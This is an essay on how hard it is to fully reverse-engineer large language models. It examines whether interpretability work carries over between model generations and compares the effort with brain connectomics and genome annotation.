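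In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez argues that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps an expert notice when something is wrong. Suppose a medical model attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because that is common at the patient's age. A doctor who learns this may know that the patient is an exception. An explanation that predicts the model's output perfectly but doesn't mention the assumption about age wouldn't help the doctor. By this standard, people don't have to read the whole explanation, as long as they can read the part that matters to them.

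Natural language autoencoders show that a description of a model's activity can be useful to both people and machines. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activity suggested that it was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and pushed Claude's activity in the direction of the difference. With a push of suitable strength, Claude ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time, a change that someone who had read the edited description could have predicted.

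The autoencoder trained on false descriptions produced text that was nearly as useful to a machine but would have misled a person. An account like that could reach level 2 but not level 3, because people couldn't use it to rewrite the network as readable code. They would also have to either trust that it was accurate or reverse-engineer how the second network encodes its meaning.

It would be more practical for machines to store the full explanation of the model and answer questions about it in words, with each answer tested by an experiment on the original model. Human work would then grow with the number of questions people ask rather than the number of parts in the model. People would understand the parts they asked about and would depend on the machines to identify other questions worth asking.

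## Does the work carry over from one model generation to the next?

Developers replace frontier models within months, so an explanation of one model may be out of date before anyone has finished it. That would matter less if researchers could reuse most of their work, which includes their tools, the list of concepts they have found, their labels for particular parts of the model, and the circuits they have traced. The evidence for reuse varies widely among these four.

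How much of the work carries over also depends heavily on how the developer made the new model. The developer may train an existing model further, for example to turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chatbot. If the developer instead starts again from random weights, no part of the new model comes from the old one.

### Tools

Methods usually carry over. Wang and colleagues invented path patching for GPT-2 small, and researchers have since used it on larger models from other developers. But many tools have to be fitted to each model separately. In October 2026 Anthropic described the J++ lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Researchers calculate it from the model's gradients, averaged over many tokens. They released the code and some finished lenses. Anyone can run the code on another open model, but a finished lens works only on the model it was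 calculated from.

Feature dictionaries, the most expensive tools of this kind, often still work after the model is trained further. When researchers moved one from the base version of Mistral 7B to the chat version, it raised the chat model's loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself, with a few extreme activations excluded from both figures. Transfer failed for the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also reports that success depends on the model and how it was fine-tuned.

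A dictionary can even help with a model of a different size. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a linear map to transfer a dictionary's weights from a small model to a larger one. Starting from those weights could halve the compute needed to train the larger model's dictionary.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, tried to connect many models to one set of tools. Each model m gets an encoder E, which turns its activation h into a vector in a shared space, and a decoder D, which turns that vector back. Training aims for

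D_m(E_m(h_m)) ≈ h_m and E_m(h_m) ≈ E_n(h_n)

so that a model can recover its own activity, and any two models m and n get nearly the same shared vector for the same text. Kim and colleagues built the space from four small models by different developers and then froze it. To add a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, they fitted only its own encoder and decoder, and 10,000 positions in ordinary text were enough.

Tools built for the shared space then worked on OLMo without retraining. One set of simple classifiers for things like refusal and toxicity averaged 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original four models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A natural language autoencoder made for Qwen2.5-7B could also describe OLMo's activity, though less accurately than Qwen's.

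However, Kim and colleagues first screened out models that did not align. The models they kept could match at least 90 per cent of test passages with a reference model, while the rejected ones matched at most 5 per cent. They connected only one layer per model, and the largest model had 14.8 billion parameters. OLMo's encoder and decoder also lost about a quarter of the variance in its activity, and anything new about the model could be in that quarter.

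### Labels on particular parts

Reusing a label means finding the same part in the new model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this under the most favourable conditions they could arrange. They took five copies of GPT-2 with the same design and training data, differing only in the random numbers they started from. After running 100 million tokens through every copy, they looked for the best match in the other four for each neuron in the first:

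excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of neurons)

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is obviously right. By this standard, 4.16 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 small (about 1,500) were universal, compared with 1.23 per cent in GPT-2 medium and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M.

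Many of the universal neurons respond to something simple, like one word, a position in the text, or a topic such as Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, the researchers found a neuron that responds to tokens starting with that letter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating universal neurons significantly increases loss. It also reports that over 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one stage of training were still universal at the next.

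The low figures don't show that the copies contain different information, because two copies could divide the same information differently among their neurons. But someone who had labeled every neuron in one copy could reuse very few of those labels for another. Transferring labels to a larger model would probably be harder still, because neurons seem to become more specific as models grow.

Features can also differ between dictionaries trained on the same model. EleutherAI trained pairs of dictionaries on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting point. An algorithm then matched features across each pair of dictionaries to make their directions as similar as possible. Some matched features were close counterparts and others were almost unrelated. On Llama 3 8B, the largest model in these tests, only 30 per cent of features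 had a counterpart. The share was higher for smaller models and smaller dictionaries. Researchers who retrain a dictionary can therefore lose most of their labels even if the model hasn't changed.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) explains that a general feature in one dictionary can also be replaced by several specific ones in another. Even a close match in direction may not be enough to show that two features are the same. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking that removing either feature has the same effect on the model's output. In the image model DINOv2, a higher share of matched pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

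### The list of concepts

Even if none of the labels from the old model carry over, researchers could still know what to look for in the new one, because it probably represents concepts the old one did, such as tax law, Portuguese and sarcasm.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared feature dictionaries for different models. It paired features that were active on the same tokens, then discarded pairs that responded to punctuation, shared no keyword or reused a feature, which typically left about 20 per cent of the pairs. It then measured how well a linear map could line up the two sets of feature directions. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and random pairs scored 0.009. The distances between features agreed much less, with a correlation of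 0.195.

One comparison was between consecutive releases, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B. After filtering, 7 per cent of the pairs remained, and the alignment score was 0.3. This is a poor result for such closely related models, but it comes from one late layer, and the two dictionaries had different sizes and designs.

More recent work has found larger overlaps. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares dictionaries of different sizes for the same model and reports that 59.7 per cent of features for a Gemini model and 66.4 per cent for a Nemotron model persisted as the dictionary grew. When the dictionaries were trained on different data, between 25 and 57 per cent of features matched under a strict rule.

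Kim and colleagues avoided the matching problem by training one dictionary on their shared space. It had 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. When two models read the same text, they had about 24 of their 32 active features in common, or 60 per cent of all the features active in either model. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary. Some of this overlap comes from the training method, which pushes the encoders to produce the same vector for the same text. The result is still useful evidence that one list of concepts can serve several models.

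There may be a general reason for such overlaps. The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever their architecture or training data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the idea behind it: images and text are both projections of the same reality, so a model that learns enough from either should end up with a similar picture. A common way to test this is to compare neighbours:

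overlap = average over inputs x of |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

Here N_A(x) is the set of k inputs that model A represents most similarly to x, and N_B(x) is the same for model B. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap between the two sets rises as models improve, even between image models and language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

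Others think the evidence has been overstated. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that similarity scores can rise simply because models get bigger and have more layers to choose a match from. They estimated how high the scores would be by chance and corrected for it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend then largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs, including how far apart they are. Larger models were still more alike in which inputs they place close together. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best match over many layers, so they regard the wider claim as still open.

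Another objection is that models may resemble each other for uninteresting reasons. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so some of the similarity comes from architecture rather than from learning about the world. The models were also most similar in the layers that process the input, before the layers that produce an answer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar representations wouldn't show that the models represent a single underlying reality.

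A concept list that works on the next model is useful whatever the answer to the philosophical question. But if models are alike partly because developers use similar architectures and data, the list could become less useful when developers change either.

### Circuits

If circuits were universal, researchers could list them in something like a periodic table and look up each new model's circuits there. Gurnee and colleagues trace this hope back to Olah. The best evidence comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. For each of four simple tasks, including "Mary and John" and "greater-than", a program searched for the smallest circuit that achieved 80 per cent of the model's performance.

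Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion, and other heads took over. The method stayed the same, with the model still detecting the repeated name, passing on a signal to ignore it and copying the other name. Tests of these steps gave similar results throughout training and in models of different sizes. Researchers would therefore have had to identify the heads again, but if they knew the method, they would have known what to look for.

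The circuits also differed between models. Pythia-160M used no duplicate token heads, though the larger models did. In the Pythia models, copy suppression heads helped with the task, but in GPT-2 small they lowered the score of the correct name. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task). Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may be solvable in more ways. All the Pythia models also share a design and training data.

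Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that GPT-2 medium has every type of component in the Mary and John circuit. They then examined a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one. The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads, or 78 per cent. The main difference was that in the colour task the model didn't make proper use of the heads that control what the name movers ignore. Adjusting four heads to work as they do in the Mary and John task raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent.

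If many tasks share heads like this, each new circuit should take less time to explain than the last. But the greater-than circuit has essentially no overlap with the Mary and John circuit. Shared components may also be so general that they explain little about either task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that ablating one task's circuit harms a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit, because the two circuits use largely the same feed-forward layers. This doesn't overturn Merullo and colleagues' result, because they counted only heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews several such studies and concludes that researchers shouldn't assume either reuse or failure in a new setting.

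Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that it isn't settled when two models have the "same" circuit. Similar representations aren't enough to establish it, because two models can use them differently. Kim and colleagues took activity from the middle of one model, translated it, and let a second model's upper layers finish the computation. Those layers could read the translated activity, but the result mostly behaved like the second model. When Llama's activity went into Qwen, for instance, the combination identified itself as Qwen.

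### Studying only what is new

Programmers reviewing an update read the changes rather than the whole program. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks. Its main tool is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced. A crosscoder is one dictionary trained on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder has to rebuild the old model's activation a and the new model's activation b from the same list of active features z:

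a ≈ D_old z and b ≈ D_new z

Each feature therefore has a direction in each model, and the lengths of those directions show which model uses it:

R = length in new / (length in old + length in new)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means only the new model does. In principle, researchers could therefore keep their old explanations and study only the features with high values.

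A concept shared by both models can look new because of how the crosscoder was trained. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. The original training method penalises long directions, so it may shrink a feature's direction to nothing in the old model even though the concept is weakly present there. It may also give one concept separate features in the two models, so that each looks exclusive. These problems were severe in a standard crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Limiting the number of active features directly, instead of penalising length, largely fixed them. The features that still looked new included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

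A crosscoder can also understate the differences between two models, because a shared feature helps rebuild both models' activity and training therefore tends to favour shared features over exclusive ones. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues noticed that exclusive features are often active on many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) dealt with this by reserving about 6,550 features for each model, 5 per cent of a dictionary of 131,072. The paper compared models from different developers and with different architectures. It found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening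 or weakening these features changed the models' answers as expected. The copyright feature is the most encouraging because the researchers had not known to look for it.

But most of the features in the reserved groups didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Some of the narrower political features appeared in only two of three training runs. The researchers also chose the 5 per cent figure themselves, so it doesn't measure how much of a model is new. The dictionary left about 18 per cent of the variance in activity unexplained. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for finding things to investigate. To reverse-engineer a model completely, researchers would also have to show that everything outside the reserved groups had stayed the same, including the way the model uses its shared features.

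### When growth swamps reuse

Suppose the old model has N parts, the new one has g times as many, and the explanations of a share s of the old parts still hold. The new model has gN parts in all, and sN of them need no new work, so

new work = gN − sN = N(g − s)

Reusing earlier work saves a fraction s/g of the job. The table applies this to an imagined successor to Kimi K3, assuming each neuron takes an hour of work. The figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured s for two successive frontier models.

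| Size of the new model | No reuse | s = 4% | s = 60% | s = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size (g = 1) | 127,000 person-years | 122,000 | 51,000 | 6,300 |
| Twice as many neurons (g = 2) | 254,000 person-years | 249,000 | 178,000 | 133,000 |
| Five times as many (g = 5) | 635,000 person-years | 630,000 | 559,000 | 514,000 |

Reuse greatly reduces the work if the new model is the same size and most explanations survive, as they might after light further training. If the model more than doubles in size, explaining the new parts takes more work than explaining the entire old model did, even if every old explanation survives. The number of neurons rose from 307,200 in GPT-2 XL in 2019 to 254 million in Kimi K3 in 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and developers often release several versions at one size. But if each generation were 2.6 times the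 size of the last, perfect reuse would still leave 1.6 times the original work.

Reusing old explanations also takes work, because a person or program has to find each old part's counterpart in the new model and check that the explanation still fits. At three minutes per part, checking would double the smallest figure in the table, from about 6,300 to 12,700 person-years.

Better tools and a longer list of concepts reduce the time needed for each part of the new model. Halving that time would halve the total at any value of g. Tools and concepts also seem to carry over much better than labels do.

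Changes in architecture make it harder to carry work over from one model to the next. Lan and colleagues could compare only models that split text into the same tokens, though later methods avoid this limit by matching passages instead of tokens. Replacing one large feed-forward block with many experts creates parts with no obvious counterpart in the old model.

Private weights limit how much outside researchers can reuse. To train a crosscoder or connect a model to a shared space, researchers need to record the model's internal activity on a large amount of text. A company can do this with its own models if it keeps the old ones, but outsiders can't do it with closed models. Outsiders can still publish methods and lists of concepts for the company to use, but they can't check whether their labels still apply to its next model.

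## What does the mapping of brains suggest?

Nobody has fully explained a large neural network, so evidence about how the work would go has to come from fields that have completed something similar. One is connectomics, in which neuroscientists map every neuron, or nerve cell, in an animal's brain and the connections between them. Researchers made the first such maps, called connectomes, by hand, and software has since taken over one stage of the work after another.

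### From slices to a wiring diagram

The usual method, which Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, describe along with several variants, has five steps:

1. Researchers chemically preserve a brain and cut it into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair.
2. An electron microscope photographs every slice. Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve the thinnest branches of neurons, or the synapses where one neuron passes signals to another.
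3. Software lines up the images and traces each cell from slice to slice.
4. People proofread the result. They join pieces of a neuron that the software has separated (split errors) and separate neurons that it has run together (merge errors).
5. A program detects the synapses, and researchers assign each neuron to a cell type.

### Fifteen years for 302 neurons

The first complete map was of *C. elegans*, a transparent roundworm one millimetre long. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) recounts how John White joined Sydney Brenner's laboratory in Cambridge in 1969 to trace the worm's neurons by computer. White built a working system, but the computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and was never good enough for the job, so he and Eileen Southgate, a technician, traced the neurons by hand. They printed the images as large photographs and followed each neuron through the stack, marking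 it with a coloured number.

*The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) covers 302 neurons. Emmons reports that later work with fluorescent markers found only one tracing error.

The project took 15 years, but Emmons doesn't say how many hours of work it involved. If two to four people worked on it full-time throughout, it took 30 to 60 person-years, or one person-year for every five to ten neurons.

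For years afterwards, nobody tried to map another nervous system this way. Emmons's group returned to the worm in 1999 to finish a map of the male's tail. People still did the tracing, but they marked the images with mouse clicks in software instead of using pen and paper. Work that had once taken over a decade now took two years.

### Half an hour per neuron in the fly

A fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, so tracing them all by hand was not feasible. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents a map of 139,255 neurons from one female fly. A neural network traced the neurons, and people corrected its work. According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, the FlyWire project involved 287 researchers, teams in more than 76 laboratories, and volunteers from the public.

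They made 3,013,513 edits. Dorkenwald and colleagues timed a sample of the work and arrived at an average of 79 seconds per edit, so

3,013,513 × 79 seconds = 66,130 hours = 33.1 person-years

That is about 4,200 neurons per person-year, or 29 minutes per neuron. This figure doesn't include the time spent on imaging, building the software or labelling cell types, whereas the estimate for the worm includes everything. The real gain was therefore smaller than these two rates suggest.

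The map is still incomplete after 33 person-years of work. Proofreaders concentrated on the thick "backbones" of neurons and mostly ignored the fine twigs, where most incoming synapses are, so only 44.7 per cent of the receiving ends of synapses belong to a proofread neuron. Raising this to 50 per cent would mean examining more than 700,000 further fragments, which would take about 14 person-years at 200 a day, a pace reported for similar work on another fly. Dorkenwald and colleagues are instead relying on better images and software to fill the gaps. They can wait because each strong connection consists of many synapses, so the map already shows nearly all the strong connections.

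An earlier project, the hemibrain, took 50 person-years of proofreading to map about 20,000 neurons in part of a fly's brain. FlyWire mapped roughly ten times as many neurons per person-year, but the comparison somewhat favors FlyWire because more than half of its neurons lie in the parts of the brain that process vision, where neurons are on average a third as long as those in the central brain.

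### Automating the proofreading

Once software could trace neurons, correcting its mistakes became the slowest step. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, tried to automate some of that work for a male fly. They trained a network on 40,000 decisions that proofreaders had already made about whether two pieces belonged to the same neuron. In this part of the work, only one proposed join in five is correct. People would find 90 per cent of the correct joins by reviewing only the 20 per cent of proposals that Autoproof rates most highly.

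They then ran Autoproof on about a million loose fragments that nobody would otherwise have examined. Two proofreaders checked a random sample of 2,000 proposed joins, and the researchers used the results to choose a cut-off with an expected error rate below 3 per cent. Autoproof attached 200,000 fragments to neurons, and the researchers accepted these joins without reviewing each one, so up to 6,000 of them may be wrong.

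The same work would have taken about four person-years by hand, yet it raised the share of synapses with both partners identified by only 1.3 percentage points. Much of the remaining work in a map like this consists of many small pieces that each matter little.

The finished map covers the male fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain about 166,000 neurons. Researchers can use it to compare male and female brains synapse by synapse, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

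General-purpose language models have been less useful for this. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini on fly and mouse data. They answered 75 to 85 per cent of questions about split errors correctly but struggled to detect merge errors, and even the best did worse than experts. *ConnectomeBench2* reports that a specialised vision model matched human accuracy at correcting split errors and identifying merge errors in mice, humans, zebrafish and flies. The model can still be less accurate on data unlike its training data.

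### The bill for a mouse brain

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as the fly. The largest finished mouse project is a map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, far less than 1 per cent of the brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports 1,046,656 edits by September 2024. If each edit took 79 seconds, as in the fly, they would have taken 11.5 person-years in total, though mouse neurons are larger and may take longer. Some cells in the volume are still much less complete than others.

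Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. By coincidence, this is close to the 127,000 person-years it would take to spend an hour on each of Kimi K3's artificial neurons. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports Wellcome's 2023 estimates that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years.

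E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a way to make neurons easier to tell apart, says proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the total cost, but the costs it lists for each stage imply a share of 86 to 95 per cent.

These estimates are already out of date. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) describe an improvement to PATHFINDER, Google's system for tracing neurons. Adding artificial neuron shapes to its training data reduced errors by 4.4 per cent, which they say would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, the total before this improvement was

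157 / 0.044 ≈ 3,600 person-years

or about a twenty-eighth of Wellcome's figure. In a test on axons (the long output branches of neurons) from mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made proofreading up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates had assumed. That would bring the total down to about 1,200 person-years. Both figures extrapolate from small samples of tissue to a whole brain.

| Brain | Neurons | Human work | Neurons per person-year |
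|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | 30–60 person-years, all steps (a guess) | 5–10 |
| Part of a fly brain (hemibrain) | about 20,000 | 50 person-years of proofreading | 400 |
| Whole fly brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 33 person-years of proofreading | 4,200 |
| Whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate | 70 million | 100,000 person-years of proofreading | 700 |
| Whole mouse brain, implied by Google's 2026 figures | 70 million | 3,600 person-years of proofreading | 19,000 |

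At 3,600 person-years, proofreading would cost $250–750 million if the cost per person-year stayed the same. It would no longer cost far more than imaging. But people would still have to do it, and Januszewski and Rieger say that human checking remains the most time-consuming step. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) also says that large maps still need proofreading after automatic tracing.

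The cost per reconstructed neuron has also fallen, from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to estimates in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Over roughly the same period, researchers moved on to brains with hundreds or thousands of times as many neurons, so the total cost of a project did not always fall.

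### Carrying labels from one fly to another

Researchers avoided a lot of labelling in FlyWire, the newer map, by matching its neurons to cell types from the hemibrain and using those types as a starting point for the central brain. FlyWire has more than 8,400 cell types, with an average of about 17 neurons per type. Where the two maps overlap, the number of neurons of each type and the strong connections between them largely agree.

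Researchers have had much less success matching neurons between neural networks. Gurnee and colleagues found close counterparts for only about 4 per cent of GPT-2 small's neurons in copies that differed only in their random starting point. Flies of the same species have nearly the same genetic instructions, which put similar neurons in similar places, whereas training doesn't specify which neuron in a network should do what.

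The fly's mushroom body, which it needs for learning about smells, is an exception. Its main neurons vary a lot between individuals, and some of their connections look almost random. Researchers can't rely on matching these neurons one by one between flies, and the same is usually true of neurons in retrained networks.

### What the finished maps explained

The worm's map quickly explained some behaviours. Emmons describes how the shapes and connections of certain motor neurons suggested that one set drives the worm forward and another drives it backward. Researchers confirmed this by killing each set with a laser. They also traced the response to a light touch from start to finish. Touch neurons in the head connect to the circuit for moving backward, and those in the tail connect to the circuit for moving forward, so the worm moves away from whatever touches it.

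Most of the worm's behaviour depends on a ring of neurons in its head, where the map showed no clear circuits. These neurons have so many connections that almost any one leads to almost any other in a few steps. The images also didn't show whether a given synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Some signals bypass the wiring, because neurons also release hormones that act on distant cells. Forty years after the map appeared, Jain and Lichtman write that a grand synthesis of the worm's genes, development, wiring and behaviour is still elusive.

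Researchers have made faster progress with the fly, partly because they can now simulate its whole brain. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite a simulation that predicts how neurons respond to tastes. It assumes that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, and it uses a software prediction of each neuron's chemical messenger to decide whether the connection excites or inhibits. These assumptions are crude. For example, an inhibitory synapse in some fly neurons can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. The simulation works despite this, which suggests that the wiring determines much of the behaviour of some circuits.

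Researchers can also use the map to form explanations that nobody has tested yet. A fly has three small extra eyes on top of its head. Dorkenwald and colleagues followed the connections from these eyes and found that many neurons receive inhibition from the eye on their own side and excitation from the eye on the other side. They propose that this wiring makes the fly roll its head and body to turn these eyes towards the light.

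These successes are still limited. Zanichelli and colleagues say that whole-brain models of the fly reproduce known circuit dynamics, and that inferring function directly from structure remains unsolved. Nobody has recorded every signal from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so researchers often have little to check a simulation against.

### Would complete data have been enough?

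Much of the data on the worm is missing, and that may be the only reason it is hard to explain. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this idea in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) using the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They simulated it playing three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. They knew every connection between its transistors and could record every signal. Then they analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience.

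Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, the equivalent of ablation, and found that some were necessary for one game but not for the others. No transistor is specific to a game, though. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding numbers, that the games use differently, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might have. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity was related to the brightness of the pixel on the screen, but this was little help in understanding their function. The methods revealed patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information.

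The same mistake is easy to make with language models. The attention head that Pythia 1B needs to answer questions about a person's beliefs might do something more general that those questions depend on, as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small turned out to do, so it isn't necessarily a "belief head".

But the experiment doesn't show that complete data is useless. Jonas and Kording mostly applied general-purpose methods rather than proposing an algorithm and testing it. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors added numbers could have given the group numbers to add and checked the results. Researchers found the modular addition algorithm in a small transformer this way.

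### Where an artificial network is easier, and where it isn't

Anyone with a neural network's weights already has a perfect map of it, including the strength and sign of every connection, and can repeat any experiment as often as they like. The work on Kimi K3 therefore needs no equivalent of the 33 person-years of proofreading for the fly, or the thousands for the mouse. The work starts roughly where the worm researchers were in 1986, but with far better tools for experiments.

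The wiring itself is less helpful, though. A typical neuron in the fly's brain receives input from 11 others and sends output to 13, counting only connections with at least five synapses. A neuron in Kimi K3 has more than 100 million possible targets. In the worm, the map explained least where the neurons were most heavily connected.

Jain and Lichtman doubt that people can reduce a brain to a simple model by hand, because evolution has filled brains with accidents and improvised fixes. They propose that "understanding" a circuit should instead mean being able to simulate its activity, predict what happens when part of it is damaged, and generate realistic new wiring. The first two would be major achievements for a brain, but anyone can do both for a neural network by running it, so Kimi K3 would already count as largely understood by this standard. Reaching level 3 requires an account that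 people can read, which connectomics hasn't produced for any whole brain.

The savings from automated proofreading may not carry over to AI models either. Whether two fragments belong to the same neuron usually has a definite answer that a trained person can see in a minute or two, and Autoproof learned from such answers. The twenty-eight-fold reduction for the mouse brain shows how quickly machines can take over a task once people have produced enough reliable answers to train them. Explanations of artificial neurons are harder to judge, and interpretability researchers have no comparable collection of correct ones for a large model.

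## What does the annotation of genomes suggest?

Genomics has a large collection of explanations that experts have checked, which interpretability lacks. Software has been copying those explanations to new cases since the 1990s, so the field has long experience of using a little careful human work to explain a very large number of parts.

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, written in four chemical letters. Sequencing a genome means reading those letters in order. Annotating it means finding the genes and working out what each one does, which for most genes means working out what its protein does. Having a neural network's weights is like having a finished sequence, so annotation is the part of genomics that resembles reverse-engineering the network.

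### Reading got cheaper

*Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), describes an effort by thousands of researchers that ran from 1990 to 2003. The United States spent about $2.7 billion on the project, which also included mapping, new technology and the genomes of other species. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence alone cost $500 million to $1 billion. The 2003 version covered 92 per cent of the genome, and researchers filled the remaining gaps, mostly in complex or repetitive stretches, only in 2022.

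Meanwhile, the cost of a draft human genome fell more than 9,000-fold, from about $14 million in 2006 to under $1,500 in late 2015. In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes sequencing machines, advertised a $60 genome, though a manufacturer's price may not include everything NHGRI counted.

NHGRI's figures typically leave out annotation, so they don't measure how its cost has changed. The growth of Swiss-Prot, the main collection of expert annotations, gives an indirect measure. Swiss-Prot is the reviewed part of the protein database UniProt, where specialists called curators read the research on a protein and summarize what it does. It grew by 1,446 entries between late January and early November 2026. Curators also revise old entries, so the number of new ones understates their work, but this growth is nothing like a 9,000-fold gain.

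### From a few experiments to 200 million labels

The most reliable way to find out what a protein does is to test it in a laboratory, for example by checking which chemical reaction it speeds up. Researchers have done this for only a tiny fraction of known proteins. Curators turn published results into entries in databases such as Swiss-Prot, which had 576,073 entries in November, based on 314,855 publications and other references (UniProt, 2026).

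Software labels the rest. The simplest method is to copy the label of the most similar protein that already has one. This often works because proteins with similar sequences usually descend from a common ancestor and may still do the same job. A more careful method uses rules that curators write. For example, a rule might assign a label only if a protein matches the pattern of a known family and has the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that the family's function depends on.

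*UniProt*, a 2014 paper about the database, describes one such rule for a family of bacterial enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions). The rule is based on seven publications about four tested proteins, and the program uses it to label similar proteins in other bacteria. Another program derived more rules by finding what Swiss-Prot entries with the same label had in common. UniProt has since added a language model that names proteins, though the International Society for Biocuration's *Biocuration Insights* cautions that curators need to validate such predictions.

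In January 2026, UniProt had 574,627 reviewed entries and 202,556,314 that software had annotated, about 350 for every reviewed one. At the year's rate of growth in reviewed entries, reviewing the automatic entries one at a time would take more than 100,000 years. The ratio also depends on what UniProt decides to include. UniProt (2025) announced that from 2026 it would keep mainly proteins from a chosen set of reference genomes. Its separate archive of protein sequences has more than a billion entries.

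Fewer proteins have been tested experimentally than the number of reviewed entries in Swiss-Prot suggests. For two thirds of the entries, even the evidence that the protein exists comes from its similarity to other proteins. Curators have checked those entries, but in most cases probably nobody has tested the protein itself.

### What copying does to errors

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often labels were wrong in four databases. They chose 37 families of enzymes with well-established functions and examined 7,255 entries labelled as members. They counted a label as wrong if the protein didn't fit the family's known pattern closely enough or lacked an amino acid that the reaction needs. Later laboratory work agreed with their method on 26 of 27 newly tested proteins.

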